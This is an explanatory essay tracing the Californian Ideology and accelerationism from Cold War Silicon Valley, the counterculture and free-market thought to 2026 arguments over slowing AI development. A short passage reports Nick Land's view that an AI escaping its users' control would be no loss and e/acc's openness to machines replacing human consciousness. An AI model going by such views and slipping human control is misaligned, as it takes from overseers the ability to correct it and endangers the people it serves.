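# The Californian Ideology and accelerationism: their origins and their influence on AI

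## What the Californian Ideology and accelerationism are

In 1995 two British critics, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, gave the name "Californian Ideology" to the mixture of counterculture individualism, free-market economics and faith in technology that they saw in Silicon Valley. Accelerationism is a family of views holding that people should speed up capitalism and technology instead of restraining them. It grew out of French philosophy of the 1970s and at first had nothing to do with the computer industry. In the 2020s, investors, engineers and politicians who want artificial intelligence built quickly and under few rules combined the two in their arguments.

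A phone call on 14 September 2026 gives an idea of how such people talk. President Trump called Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was giving an interview on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put the call on speaker. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Trump told Huang, "The robots will not be taking over," and said of the recent warnings about an AI catastrophe, "The whole thing is a hoax."

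Those warnings had come only days earlier. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned, saying that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had endorsed it. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent on the day of the call, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Trump told the audience that the resistance to AI helped "political people" and perhaps China, complained about states that refuse permits for data centres, and called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". Huang was milder, praising Coxon's courage and saying that a company should pause if it feels out of control, though he also called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science".

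The summit's hosts run *All-In*, a podcast by four technology investors. One of them, David Sacks, had been President Trump's chief adviser on AI for the first year of his second term. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, called both the podcast's circle and the president's policy "accelerationist".

Commercial and political interests partly explain the outlook in that room. Nvidia sells the chips that advanced AI runs on, and Trump gave wealth and China as his reasons. But a chipmaker thinking only of profit might just as easily ask the government for subsidies, guaranteed orders or rules that shut out competitors. Those interests don't fully explain the belief that the state should stand aside and that nobody can or should hold a technology back. People were arguing for that belief long before Nvidia had anything to gain from it.

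### The terms

Libertarians hold that individual liberty is the chief political good and that the state should do little beyond protecting people, their property and their contracts. Techno-libertarians, also called cyberlibertarians, apply this view to digital technology, which they believe increases individual freedom and should be free from state interference. Neoliberalism overlaps with libertarianism. It is the set of ideas and policies, dominant in Britain and the United States from about 1980, that extend markets and competition into more of life through deregulation, privatisation and free trade. Neoliberals rely on a fairly strong state to create markets and keep them open, whereas libertarians prefer a smaller state. Few people call themselves neoliberals, and the term is used mostly by critics.

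Technological determinism combines the claim that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people decide, with the claim that technology drives social change. A person can hold one without the other. For example, a historian who thinks the printing press caused the Reformation need not think that somebody was bound to invent the press. Full determinists believe both claims, so they tend to see the future as something to predict and adapt to, with little room for choice.

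Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Transhumanists are often interested in AGI because it could do the medical and scientific research their goals depend on.

### What each one holds

The core belief of the Californian Ideology is that networked computers will give individuals the power that governments and large organisations now hold. Its adherents see free markets as the natural setting for this freedom and believe that state interference only does harm. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron described it as a "bizarre fusion" of San Francisco's bohemians with the high-tech industry. Some adherents wanted an electronic meeting place where everyone could speak without censorship, and others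 wanted an electronic marketplace. Barbrook and Cameron argue that technological determinism let them share a creed. Because they all expected the machines to bring about a good future, they never had to fight over what that future would be.

Accelerationists hold that capitalism and technology form a self-reinforcing process, that attempts to restrain it are futile or harmful, and that it should be pushed further. They disagree about where it leads. In the version that most interested the British critic Benjamin Noys, which he summarised in *Malign Velocities* (2014), the only way out of capitalism is to take it further, until it breaks its own limits.

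Nick Land, the British philosopher whose writing first got Noys thinking about the subject, sees no such exit. In an essay reposted by the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017), Land contrasted capitalism with a thermostat, which uses negative feedback to bring a room back to a set temperature. He argued that capitalism left to itself works by positive feedback. Commerce stimulates industry and industry stimulates commerce, so each round makes the next one larger. In his account, the process has no goal outside its own growth. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he wrote. The investors around *All-In* want something much less strange, which is more growth and more wealth with capitalism intact, but the word "accelerationism" now covers all of these positions.

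Proponents of the Californian Ideology and accelerationists both see technology as a force that drives itself and politics as an obstacle to it. Barbrook and Cameron reported that the executive editor of *Wired*, the magazine of the 1990s internet boom, equated the invisible hand of the market with Darwinian evolution. On this view, a government that regulates is defying nature, and its efforts will backfire. Land objects that political deliberation is too slow. Because technological change keeps getting faster, a public debate about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late".

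If nobody can stop the process, nobody needs to speed it up, and lobbying for it wastes money. Determinists can answer that governments can delay what they cannot prevent, and that delay does harm. Land allowed for "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions". This answer is coherent, but it concedes a lot, because if a legislature can delay a technology by twenty years, or decide who owns it when it arrives, much of what people care about is still open to decision.

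The two differ over the place of human beings. The Californian ideologue values technology for what individuals can do with it. Encryption and digital money, for instance, let people deal with one another without asking permission. Land gives the individual no such standing, and in his picture freedom, if the word still applies, belongs to capital. The difference matters most once machines begin to outdo people. A Californian ideologue would count an AI that escaped its users' control as a failure, because the technology was meant to serve them. For Land, the process was heading towards that loss of control anyway, and he gave no reason to regret it. He wrote that accelerationism, in its "colder variants", "tends to laugh".

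Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and advocates the fastest possible growth of AI and energy use, leaves this question open. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) describes the movement's aim as spreading human consciousness through the universe, and adds in brackets "or whatever replaces that consciousness", so the aim could be met even if something else replaced human consciousness.

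### The violent doctrine of the same name

White supremacists also use the word "accelerationism", for a plan to make society collapse. They believe that liberal democracy is beyond repair and that murder, terrorism and sabotage will set off a racial conflict from which a white state can emerge. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 used the word in a heading of his manifesto. Researchers often call this doctrine militant accelerationism to distinguish it from other kinds.

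American neo-Nazis were already advocating terror as a way to wreck the existing order in the 1970s, but the far right took up the word "accelerationism" only in the 2010s. Several analysts think the word reached them through Land, who had by then moved towards neoreaction, an online movement whose followers reject democracy and want states run like companies. Noys compared the attacks to the "strategy of tension" in 1970s Italy, when far-right groups used violence to destabilise the country and encourage an authoritarian response. He added that for lone attackers the ideology is often little more than a label or a meme.

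The two doctrines share the word "accelerationism" and are probably connected through Land, but they have opposite aims. Because industrial society depends on electricity, militant accelerationists encourage attacks on power grids, while accelerationists in the AI industry want to build more power stations.

### Who chose the labels, and what "ideology" means

Critics invented several of the names in this history. "Californian Ideology" comes from Barbrook and Cameron, who opposed the ideology. Noys introduced "accelerationism" as a term of criticism in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, and others took up the idea with approval only later, according to *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*. Noys later found that the word occurs in *Lord of Light*, a 1967 science-fiction novel by Roger Zelazny, which he had read but forgotten as a source. The computer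 scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, also critics, coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven belief systems, from transhumanism to longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). They say these belief systems share one origin and drive the pursuit of general AI.

Supporters, on the other hand, coined "e/acc" themselves. "Techno-optimism" is an older and vaguer word that the investor Marc Andreessen adopted as a label in 2023. Who chose the name matters somewhat, because people who write "e/acc" in their social-media profiles have chosen to join a movement, while those whom a critic groups together as Californian ideologues may never have heard of one another. The critic still has to show that they believe the same things.

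The word "ideology" has two common meanings. In ordinary use, it is any connected set of beliefs about how society works and ought to work, such as socialism, liberalism or environmentalism. Karl Marx and his followers use it more narrowly for beliefs that serve the interests of a class, typically by making an arrangement that benefits that class look natural or good for everybody.

Barbrook meant "ideology" in the Marxist sense. In an interview in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), he said that he and Cameron had "nicked" their title from Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*. He explained that Marx and Engels did not mean that all Germans thought alike, but that this kind of politics could only have arisen in 1840s Germany. Likewise, he said, only 1990s California could have combined hippies with neoliberalism. According to Barbrook, the ideology is aimed at technicians and designers,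 a class somewhere between small proprietors and well-paid employees, and works "to mobilize them behind big capital and corporations".

Barbrook therefore thinks the ideas explain little. "It's not ideology that creates reality," he told Schneider, calling ideology an epiphenomenon, a by-product of economic life with no power to steer it. His view contradicts the claim that the Californian Ideology, which he and Cameron named, helped to shape the AI industry. His evidence came partly from his own experience. He and Cameron had written the essay to attract students to a master's degree at their London university that would teach a different approach to technology, but during the dot-com boom companies kept luring those students away with enormous salaries. The anecdote shows that money can beat a well-argued critique, but not that beliefs never influence what people with money do, such as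 which companies they fund or which laws they ask for.

The Marxist sense also makes it easy to argue badly, by treating the fact that someone profits from a belief as a refutation of it. Huang has an interest in dismissing AI catastrophe, which is a reason to check what he says, but he could still be right. He has used the same kind of argument against the other side. Scribner reported that, days before the summit, Huang suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity is good for firms that sell security: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem."

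### Two lines of descent

The Californian Ideology grew out of the military-funded laboratories of the Cold War, the Bay Area counterculture and the revival of free-market economics. In *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, the sociologist Thomas Streeter traced this mixture through two writers on computing, Stewart Brand and Theodor Nelson. *Wired* brought it to a wide public in the 1990s. The extropians, libertarian transhumanists who organised in California from 1988, added the hope of leaving biology behind and an early interest in machines more intelligent than people. Accelerationism began in Paris in 1972, when the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might be to "accelerate the process" of the market. In the 1990s Land and his colleagues at the University of Warwick, in England, rewrote that suggestion in the language of cybernetics and science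 fiction. Around 2010 a new generation revived it and split into left and right, and in 2022 the founders of e/acc adopted the name for a movement about AI.

The Californian Ideology and accelerationism came close to each other nearly thirty years before e/acc, and critics on the left noticed the resemblance. In their 1995 essay, Barbrook and Cameron complained that fashionable European academics were imitating the extropians, citing in a note the programme of Virtual Futures '95, a conference at Warwick. Noys came across Land's work in the early 1990s while writing a thesis on the French writer Georges Bataille. He read it alongside discussions of the New Right's aim to "dissolve" the state, and coined the phrase "Deleuzian Thatcherism" to describe it. Neither the note nor the phrase is evidence that anyone in Silicon Valley was reading Land at the time.

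## Cold War laboratories, the counterculture and free-market politics, 1945 to 1993

Techno-libertarianism took hold in Silicon Valley, a region that the state had paid to develop. The American military was one of the valley's first big customers. As late as 1990, Lockheed's missile and space division employed 20,000 people in Santa Clara County, the centre of the valley, and had defence sales of $5.1 billion from products such as the Trident missile and spy satellites. Heinrich (2002), in *Cold War Armory*, contrasts figures like these with the view of a venture capitalist who had worked in the valley since 1963 and told the *New York Times* in 2000, "I don't think government ever had a role in it."

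### Public money

After the Second World War Frederick Terman, Stanford University's dean of engineering, obtained Navy money for research on microwave tubes, which armed forces use in radar and to jam enemy radar. Terman urged professors and students to start companies based on their inventions, and in 1951 Stanford opened an industrial park for those companies. Varian Associates, the first tenant, had begun by making tubes for atomic bomb fuses, and it built its laboratory in the park with a $1.5 million loan from the Defense Department. Such firms were vulnerable to cuts in military spending. When the Pentagon reduced its purchases in 1963, Varian made 65 per cent of its sales to the military, and the company lost $1 million the next year.

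With the integrated circuit, or chip, which combines many transistors on one piece of silicon, the government mattered mainly as a buyer. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented the chip in 1958, and the military paid for little of the research, according to Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*. Texas Instruments spent its own money because it expected the armed forces to want the result. They did. The History of Computer Communications gives these yearly figures:

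| Year | All chips shipped ($ million) | Shipped to the US government ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% |

By 1978 the share had fallen to 10 per cent. The early orders mattered so much because manufacturers learned to make chips at lower cost as they produced more. Mowery reports that each doubling of total output cut the cost of production by 20 to 30 per cent. At 25 per cent per doubling, five doublings cut the cost to less than a quarter of its original level, a price ordinary businesses can afford. NASA's Apollo guidance computer alone used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to *1962*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's history of the industry.

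Government orders probably helped start-ups more than research grants did. In 1959 new firms received only 22 per cent of federal research contracts but made 63 per cent of semiconductor sales. New firms also benefited from the antitrust case that the Justice Department brought in 1949 against AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor. After the 1956 settlement, AT&T licensed its semiconductor patents to any applicant at nominal rates.

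ARPA, the Defense Department research agency founded in 1958, paid for computing research at universities and institutes and built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The Stanford Research Institute ran one of the ARPANET's first four nodes in 1969.

The historian Margaret O'Mara, who wrote *The Code* (2019), thinks that how the government spent the money mattered as well as how much it spent. In an interview with Good Authority, she described the spending as decentralised and competitive, with the money going to private contractors and universities. "There was never a plan," she said at the Hoover Institution. This may partly explain why the beneficiaries so easily forgot the state's role. To an engineer whose small company had beaten its rivals to a contract, the process felt like a market. Secrecy also hid much of the spending, since about half of Lockheed's revenue came from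 programmes the government did not officially acknowledge.

Public money only partly explains the valley's growth. By the 1970s chipmakers made only a tenth of their sales to the military. Heinrich also credits the valley's venture capital, its informal business culture and the ties between its companies and universities. But when Japanese firms took over the market for memory chips in the 1980s, the chipmakers sought federal help again. In 1987 fourteen American companies and the government set up Sematech, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the companies matched it. Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, became Sematech's first chief executive.

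T. J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chipmaker Cypress, attacked Sematech as a subsidy for big companies. American firms recovered their lead in the early 1990s, though how much Sematech helped is uncertain. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that its members had cut their own research spending by about $300 million. The companies may simply have stopped duplicating one another's work, but the estimate suggests that public money doesn't always add to private effort.

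### From the commune to the computer network

In 1964 few students in Berkeley would have seen computers as a tool for freedom. Marchers in the Free Speech Movement hung punched computer cards around their necks, and one wore a sign asking the university not to "fold, bend, spindle or mutilate" him. By the mid-1990s pundits and investors expected networked computers to make companies less hierarchical and do away with nation-states. Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) traces much of this change to Stewart Brand, a Stanford graduate who was good at introducing people to one another.

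Turner's account starts in the military laboratories, where scientists, soldiers and engineers worked across disciplines and with less regard for rank than their public image suggested. They also adopted cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves through feedback, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had developed partly out of wartime work on tracking aircraft. Cybernetics gave the counterculture a vocabulary that described forests, computers and societies as systems for processing information. Turner argues that the idea of the world as one connected pattern comforted young people who had grown up under the threat of nuclear war.

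Among the young rebels, the New Left organised, marched and chose leaders, while the people Turner calls the New Communalists gave up on politics and hoped to change society by changing consciousness. Americans founded about 600 communes in the two centuries before 1965, and between 2,000 and 6,000 in the next seven years. The New Communalists loathed missiles and bureaucracies but liked stereos, strobe lights and LSD, which they saw as small technologies that individuals could use to transform themselves.

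Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog* for them in 1968. The first edition had 61 pages and 133 items, including a one-man sawmill and a $4,900 Hewlett-Packard calculator. Brand printed reviews of the goods, many of them by readers, and told people where to buy them, but did not sell them himself. He wrote inside the cover, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." There he contrasted the failings of government, big business, schools and churches with a growing "realm of intimate, personal power". The 1971 edition sold more than a million copies. Readers took from the catalog the belief that people could free themselves with good tools and good information, without first winning an election.

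Some readers of the *Catalog* built computers. Douglas Engelbart ran a laboratory a few streets from Brand's office in Menlo Park, which ARPA had helped to fund since 1963. In December 1968 his team showed 3,000 engineers a system with a mouse, linked text and shared documents, and Brand operated one of the cameras. Turner also found admirers of the *Catalog* at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Alan Kay, who worked there on a computer for individual use, took the centre's librarian to Brand's shop, where they bought a copy of every book.

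The engineering owed much more to the military than to the communes. Kay modelled his work on a doctoral thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a programming language simple enough for children, and many of his colleagues came from ARPA projects. The *Catalog* gave these engineers a flattering way to think about their work when the Vietnam War had discredited its military sponsors. Brand flattered them further in *Rolling Stone* in 1972, when he reported on long-haired programmers playing the game Spacewar at Stanford and announced that computers were "coming to the people". He portrayed the programmers as cultural revolutionaries, in contrast to the planners, whom he saw as bureaucrats.

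Computer hobbyists put Brand's talk of tools into practice. The *People's Computer Company*, a newspaper whose staff laid out its first issues on the *Catalog*'s equipment, taught some 8,000 readers to program. In 1975 several of its staff helped Lee Felsenstein, an engineer and antiwar activist, and others to start the Homebrew Computer Club, where members shared designs and advice. Some members went on to start companies, including Apple.

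The communes had mostly failed, but Brand moved their ideals online in 1985, when he and the entrepreneur Larry Brilliant founded the WELL (Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link), a conferencing system that people reached by telephone line. *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy* (Turner, 2005) shows how closely the WELL followed communal practice. Its early managers had spent years at The Farm, a commune in Tennessee. They avoided settling quarrels and gave each user a "Bozo filter" to hide posts by people that user disliked. In six years the managers removed only three members, and they let all three return.

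The WELL was also a business, and a good place to look for work. In the early 1980s people in the Bay Area's computer industry stayed in a job for two or three years on average, so they needed contacts. A newspaper columnist noticed the posts of Reva Basch, a freelance researcher, and hired her and several other members to fill in for him during his vacation. Her writing for him led to a regular, well-paid column elsewhere. Members learned to describe insecure employment in the language of community, and because Brand gave journalists free accounts, that language spread far beyond the few thousand people who used the system. It suggested more equality than there was, since in 1992 seventy people, about one per cent of the members, wrote half of everything on the WELL.

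### Order without a planner

While Brand's readers were losing interest in government, writers on the right were arguing that people could manage with less of it. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek published *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay on what central planners cannot know. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin or switch to something else, though hardly any of them know why it has become scarce. To get the same result, a planner would have to find out what each manufacturer knows about his machines, stocks and customers, and much of that knowledge would be out of date before it arrived. Hayek used the term "spontaneous order" for the order that arises from many separate choices like these without a planner. In the 1970s he remarked that researchers in cybernetics were studying self-organising systems of the same kind.

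Hayek always thought that such an order needed a state. Strangers trade more readily when courts protect property and enforce contracts. He also accepted a guaranteed minimum income. His argument is strongest against officials who set prices and production targets. It is less useful for a product that has no ordinary buyers yet, such as chips in 1962, when only the government would pay the price.

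The novelist Ayn Rand defended capitalism on moral grounds. In *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), inventors and industrialists tired of taxes and regulation withdraw to a hidden valley in Colorado, and the economy collapses without them. Rand's capitalism depends on a few exceptional people who deserve everything they earn, whereas Hayek thought that luck often decides who gets rich. Rand also disliked hippies. In 1969 she compared the crowd at the Woodstock festival with the people who had gone to watch the launch of Apollo 11. She much preferred the people at the launch, although she opposed government spending on space exploration in principle.

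In *The Third Wave* (1980), Alvin and Heidi Toffler divided history into an age of farming, an age of industry and a coming age of information. They argued that industrial society had needed mass production, mass media and large central governments, and that all of these would break up as computers let people produce and communicate in smaller units. Both Tofflers had been Marxists when young, and they kept Marx's assumption that the way people produce things shapes their politics. Their scheme appealed to Newt Gingrich, a Republican congressman from Georgia, because it made big government look outdated as well as expensive.

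George Gilder came to computers through anti-feminism and free-market economics. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who wrote her dissertation on the technological right of the 1980s and 1990s, described his path on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us in 2024. Gilder, a protégé of the conservative editor William F. Buckley, made his name in the 1970s as an opponent of feminism. He feared that the contraceptive pill, easier divorce and welfare payments were making the male breadwinner obsolete. By the early 1980s he saw entrepreneurs as the remedy, and he became a leading advocate of supply-side economics, the theory that lower taxes on investment and business produce more growth. Lewis sees these views as one consistent ideology, in which the entrepreneur restores both the economy and the family.

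In *Microcosm* (1989) Gilder argued that the chip itself favoured this world. As engineers pack more transistors onto a chip, each transistor becomes faster and cheaper, while the wiring between chips remains slow and expensive. It is therefore cheaper to put computing power on a single chip on somebody's desk than in a mainframe in a basement. Gilder concluded that power would pass from central institutions to individuals. Wealth would lie in ideas, which their owners could carry out of reach of any government, and he called this development "the overthrow of matter".

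The engineering was broadly right for its time, but the politics does not follow from it. Turner cites Shoshana Zuboff, who showed that companies can use desktop computers to tie employees more closely to the organisation. Computing also still depended on matter, and making chips left toxic waste. McCray (2019), in *Silicon Valley*, a review of O'Mara's book, notes that Santa Clara County has 29 sites on the federal list for toxic clean-up, the densest concentration in the country, mostly where firms such as Fairchild and Hewlett-Packard made semiconductors. The price of a chip had not included the cost of the clean-up, so buyers could not learn of that cost from the price in the way that Hayek's tin buyers learned of a shortage.

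### Kevin Kelly and *Wired*

Kevin Kelly combined these ideas more completely than anyone else. He had edited Brand's magazine, the successor to the *Catalog*, and helped to set up the WELL, whose founders wanted it to be profitable, self-governing and open to redesign by its users. In *Out of Control* (1994) he looked for the same pattern in nature, machines and business. A beehive chooses a new home although no bee is in charge. He also described an experiment in which thousands of people in a Las Vegas auditorium played the video game Pong by holding up coloured paddles, and each half of the room steered its bat without a leader. Kelly thought that in ecosystems, computer networks and markets too, many simple parts followed local rules and responded to one another, and that the whole adapted better than a central controller could make it.

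Wiener's cybernetics had been a science of control, useful for aiming guns. Kelly kept the idea of feedback but dropped the controller. He acknowledged that swarms waste effort and that nobody can fully predict, understand or control them. He paid less attention to who writes the rules, although somebody had designed the Pong game, and Brand and Brilliant had decided how to divide the WELL's profits. An ecosystem can also recover from a shock that kills most of the animals in it, so the resilience of a system does not guarantee the safety of its members.

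Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe launched *Wired* in San Francisco in 1993, and Kelly became its executive editor. Gilder and members of the WELL wrote for the magazine and appeared in it, and Gingrich appeared on one cover. Turner thinks the former hippies and the Republicans had more in common than either side's reputation suggests. Both admired entrepreneurs, trusted elites with technical skill, and distrusted the traditional institutions of government. The magazine's libertarianism also came from Rossetto, who as a student in 1971 had co-written a long article for the *New York Times* on libertarianism as the creed of a new right.

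### The historians' dispute

Turner noted in *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology* that earlier scholars had mostly explained digital utopianism in one of two ways. Some thought that people place the same hopes in every new technology, from the telephone to the aeroplane. Others, including Barbrook and Cameron, thought it was the self-serving creed of a rising class. Turner asked who had attached these particular hopes to computers, drawing on interviews with Brand and a dozen other central figures and on the archives of the *Catalog* and the WELL. He argued that the New Communalists had embraced technology and enterprise from the start, and so rejected the familiar story that business corrupted the counterculture. His evidence is good on how people in this network thought but weaker on how much the network mattered to people outside it. Several of his interviewees were also recalling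 their influences more than thirty years later.

O'Mara gives government a more central role. Her evidence from federal contracts, tax law, immigration law and lobbying records explains the companies better than Turner's does. Her book also helps explain the valley's ideas. McCray highlights its account of speeches by David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard, who by the mid-1960s was praising free enterprise to civic groups while his industry accepted large federal contracts. Those speeches came before the *Whole Earth Catalog*, so at least some of the valley's free-market rhetoric owed nothing to Brand and came from an older kind of business conservatism.

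The writer Malcolm Harris explains this history mainly through capital. Bunk's *The Palo Alto System* observes that his *Palo Alto* (2023) leaves out Brand and makes Herbert Hoover, the Stanford graduate who became president, a central figure. Harris told 48 Hills (2023) that Stanford was the archetypal Cold War university, where professors at a non-profit institution turned publicly funded findings into private companies. He also covers the people who fought this. Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Children of California Shall Be Our Children* describes his account of the student radicals who occupied a Stanford electronics laboratory and got classified research removed from the campus. Harris sees the fight as a class conflict over technology that Turner's New Communalists stayed out of. He explains well who profited, but offers less on why engineers who could have seen themselves as military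 contractors or company men preferred to see themselves as rebels.

Lewis challenges Turner more directly, since she too is explaining where the ideas came from. She draws on conservative magazines and think tanks that most histories of the internet leave out. *Forbes ASAP*, a supplement that carried a long essay by Gilder in almost every issue, went to some 800,000 *Forbes* subscribers. *Upside*, which two young conservatives founded in Silicon Valley, put him on its cover. Gilder came to his faith in the chip through Buckley's conservatism and support for tax cuts, not through the counterculture. Circulation doesn't measure influence, however, and Gilder's admirers have sometimes exaggerated his. A reviewer for *boundary 2* tried to trace the often repeated claim that he was President Reagan's most quoted living author, and found that every citation led back to a single article.

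Even so, Lewis has shown that conservatives brought their own programme to the internet rather than just borrowing Brand's. Both groups agreed that government should keep out, but Brand's circle thought that hierarchies would then dissolve. In Lewis's account, Gilder and his allies thought that the state was suppressing natural hierarchies, which would return once it stopped interfering.

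## The 1995 essay and the politics of the early internet, 1994 to 2000

In August 1994 George Gilder and Alvin Toffler helped to turn their theories into a political programme for the internet, *Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994). Their co-authors were Esther Dyson, who ran a newsletter on the computer industry, and George Keyworth, who had been President Reagan's science adviser. The Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank close to Newt Gingrich, published the text, which most people know by its subtitle, "A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age".

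The four writers opened with a claim from Gilder, that "the overthrow of matter" was the central event of the century, and took their division of history into three ages from the Tofflers. They argued that in the new age wealth came increasingly from knowledge tailored to one user at one moment, and that no central bureaucracy could manage a society that depended on it. They expected government to shrink by half or more.

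Dyson and colleagues based their economic case on a distinction between two kinds of competition. They argued that competition among many firms selling nearly the same product lowers prices but yields only a better horse, whereas competition between different technologies yields the car. IBM had more than half of the world computer market in 1980, but start-ups selling personal computers then overtook the older companies while the government, in their account, paid no attention. They left out the government chip orders and research grants that had prepared the way for those start-ups.

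They wanted the government to replace the regulation of telephone and cable prices with antitrust law, allow faster tax write-offs for computers, and define clear property rights in everything from radio spectrum to software. They thought this would take more government activity than any period since the New Deal had seen. They also wanted regulators to let cable and telephone companies build a network together, which is hard to reconcile with their praise of competition, since they had just named cable as one of the rivals breaking the telephone monopoly. Moore (1995), in *Cyberspace Inc and the Robber Baron Age*, drew attention to the manifesto's promoters, "both alleged and concealed", and his title likens those he thought it would benefit to robber barons.

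Dyson and colleagues thought the new age would come whether or not the public chose it. "The Third Wave will arrive," they wrote, and they considered only the transition open to dispute. Barbrook and Cameron attacked this sort of certainty a year later in *Mute*, a London magazine of art and politics.

### The essay, step by step

Barbrook and Cameron explained the Californian Ideology through the working lives of its believers. They borrowed the term "virtual class" for the engineers, programmers, game developers and other specialists the new industries depended on. Managers could not put these people on an assembly line or replace them with machines, so they hired them on fixed-term contracts. The specialists earned good money and had a lot of say over where and how fast they worked, but had no guarantee of another contract. They did not have the hippies' free time, so they looked for fulfilment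 in their work. The ideology suited them because it promised both personal freedom and success in the market.

The essay's evidence was thin. Barbrook told Schneider that he and Cameron were too busy setting up their degree course in 1995 to do their own research in the Bay Area. They relied on books, magazines and online sources, although Barbrook had spent the summer of 1981 in California for his doctorate. David Hudson, who wrote about internet culture at the time, objected that they had treated *Wired* as representative of a whole industry, in which people held many ideologies. Later fieldwork partly supports their account. *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) cites Alice Marwick's study of social-media start-ups in the 2000s, in which she found an almost mythological trust in entrepreneurs. Her study shows that the outlook existed, but not how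 many engineers held it in 1995.

According to Cameron, the London designers he and Barbrook hoped to recruit read the *Guardian*, voted Labour and opposed privatising the health service, but repeated what they had read in *Wired* about the internet. If he was right, a person could apply the ideology to the internet without applying it to anything else.

"The Californian Ideology" argues that the New Left and the New Right could share a creed because both believed in technological determinism. It traces this belief to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, who predicted in the 1960s that electronic media would break the power of big business and big government. Activists expected this to bring collective freedom, while free-marketeers expected individual freedom to trade.

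Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, replied in *Mute* that faith in technology was "hardly a defining characteristic" of the movement he remembered. The longer version of the essay, which Lovink (1995) posted to the mailing list nettime that December, treats the radicals who campaigned against militarism and racism and those who rebelled through their style of life as one group. Turner later separated the activists from the communards, who had given up on politics. In 2023 Barbrook accepted this distinction and praised Turner for showing that *Wired*'s editors came from a group "that was never on the left". This concession weakens the essay's argument somewhat, because if the people around *Wired* had always liked enterprise and disliked politics, their friendship with Gingrich needs much less explaining, and technological determinism is no longer the only basis for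 the alliance.

Barbrook and Cameron linked each of the Californian Ideology's two futures to particular people. Howard Rheingold, a writer and member of the WELL, advocated the electronic meeting place, where he expected people to give information away. They called this meeting place an "agora," after the public square of a Greek city. Gingrich and the Tofflers advocated the electronic market. Barbrook and Cameron criticized Californians for believing in both futures without examining either.

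In *Revisiting The Californian Ideology*, Polaine (2020), a former student of the pair, holds that both futures arrived and strengthened each other. Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, think the market turned into platform capitalism, in which a few companies own the places where other people trade and talk. The two judgements are compatible if the agora was built on private property. Barbrook described the WELL this way to Schneider, saying that it operates like a collective although "someone owns the collective".

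The essay was strongest on public money. Barbrook and Cameron pointed to Pentagon contracts, state-built irrigation and universities, and chipmakers' willingness to take federal help against Japan. They wrote that Americans had state planning too, but "prefer to call it the defence budget". The record of government orders for chips supports their main point. But a libertarian can fully acknowledge the subsidies and still want the state to withdraw now, because having paid for a technology doesn't mean the government should keep directing it.

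### Jefferson, the Golem and Minitel

*Wired* and its circle liked to call their goal "Jeffersonian democracy", in which independent citizens govern themselves with little interference from central government. Barbrook and Cameron replied that Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal, was also one of the largest slave-owners in the country. They thought liberal individualism left out what his life showed, that some people's independence depended on other people's forced labour. In California in 1995, they saw telephone companies neglecting poor inner-city districts and *Wired* denouncing any rule that would make those companies serve everyone.

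According to Barbrook, nothing in the essay annoyed Rossetto and Rheingold more. A person can admire Jefferson's idea of self-government and abhor slavery, so Jefferson's ownership of slaves does not refute the idea. The argument about access is stronger, because a network that excludes the poor can't be the public square of a democracy. Barbrook and Cameron overreached when they called the high-tech industries "an integral part of this racist Republican coalition". They had evidence of racist campaigning in the 1994 elections, but none that the industry had supported it, and their own list of converts to the ideology included Bill Clinton, a Democrat.

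"The Californian Ideology" links AI to slavery. Thomas Jefferson had fitted his house with a dumb waiter, a small lift for dishes, which spared him some contact with his slaves. Barbrook and Cameron argued that rich white Californians relied on darker-skinned people to work in their factories, pick their crops and mind their children, but feared them. They saw AI as the dream of a servant who could not rebel, and compared it to the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, but with "innards" of sand, the raw material of silicon chips. They thought the dream was bound to fail because people would always have to invent, build and maintain the machines.

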